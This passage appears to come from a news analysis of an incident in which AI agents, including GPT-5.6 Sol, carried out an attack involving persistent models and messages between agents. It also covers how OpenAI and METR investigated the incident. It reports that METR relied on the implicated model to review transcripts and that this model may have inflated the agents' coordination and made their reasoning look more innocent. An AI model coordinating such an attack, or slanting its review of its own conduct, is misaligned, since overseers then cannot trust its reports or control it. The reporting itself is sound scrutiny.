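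OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It has an interest in that conclusion, and the related episodes in its own report make the combination look less rare. METR's investigation was more independent, but OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. That period excluded the episodes in May and on 19 July.

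METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. METR warns that the model may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were and made their reasoning look more innocent than it was.
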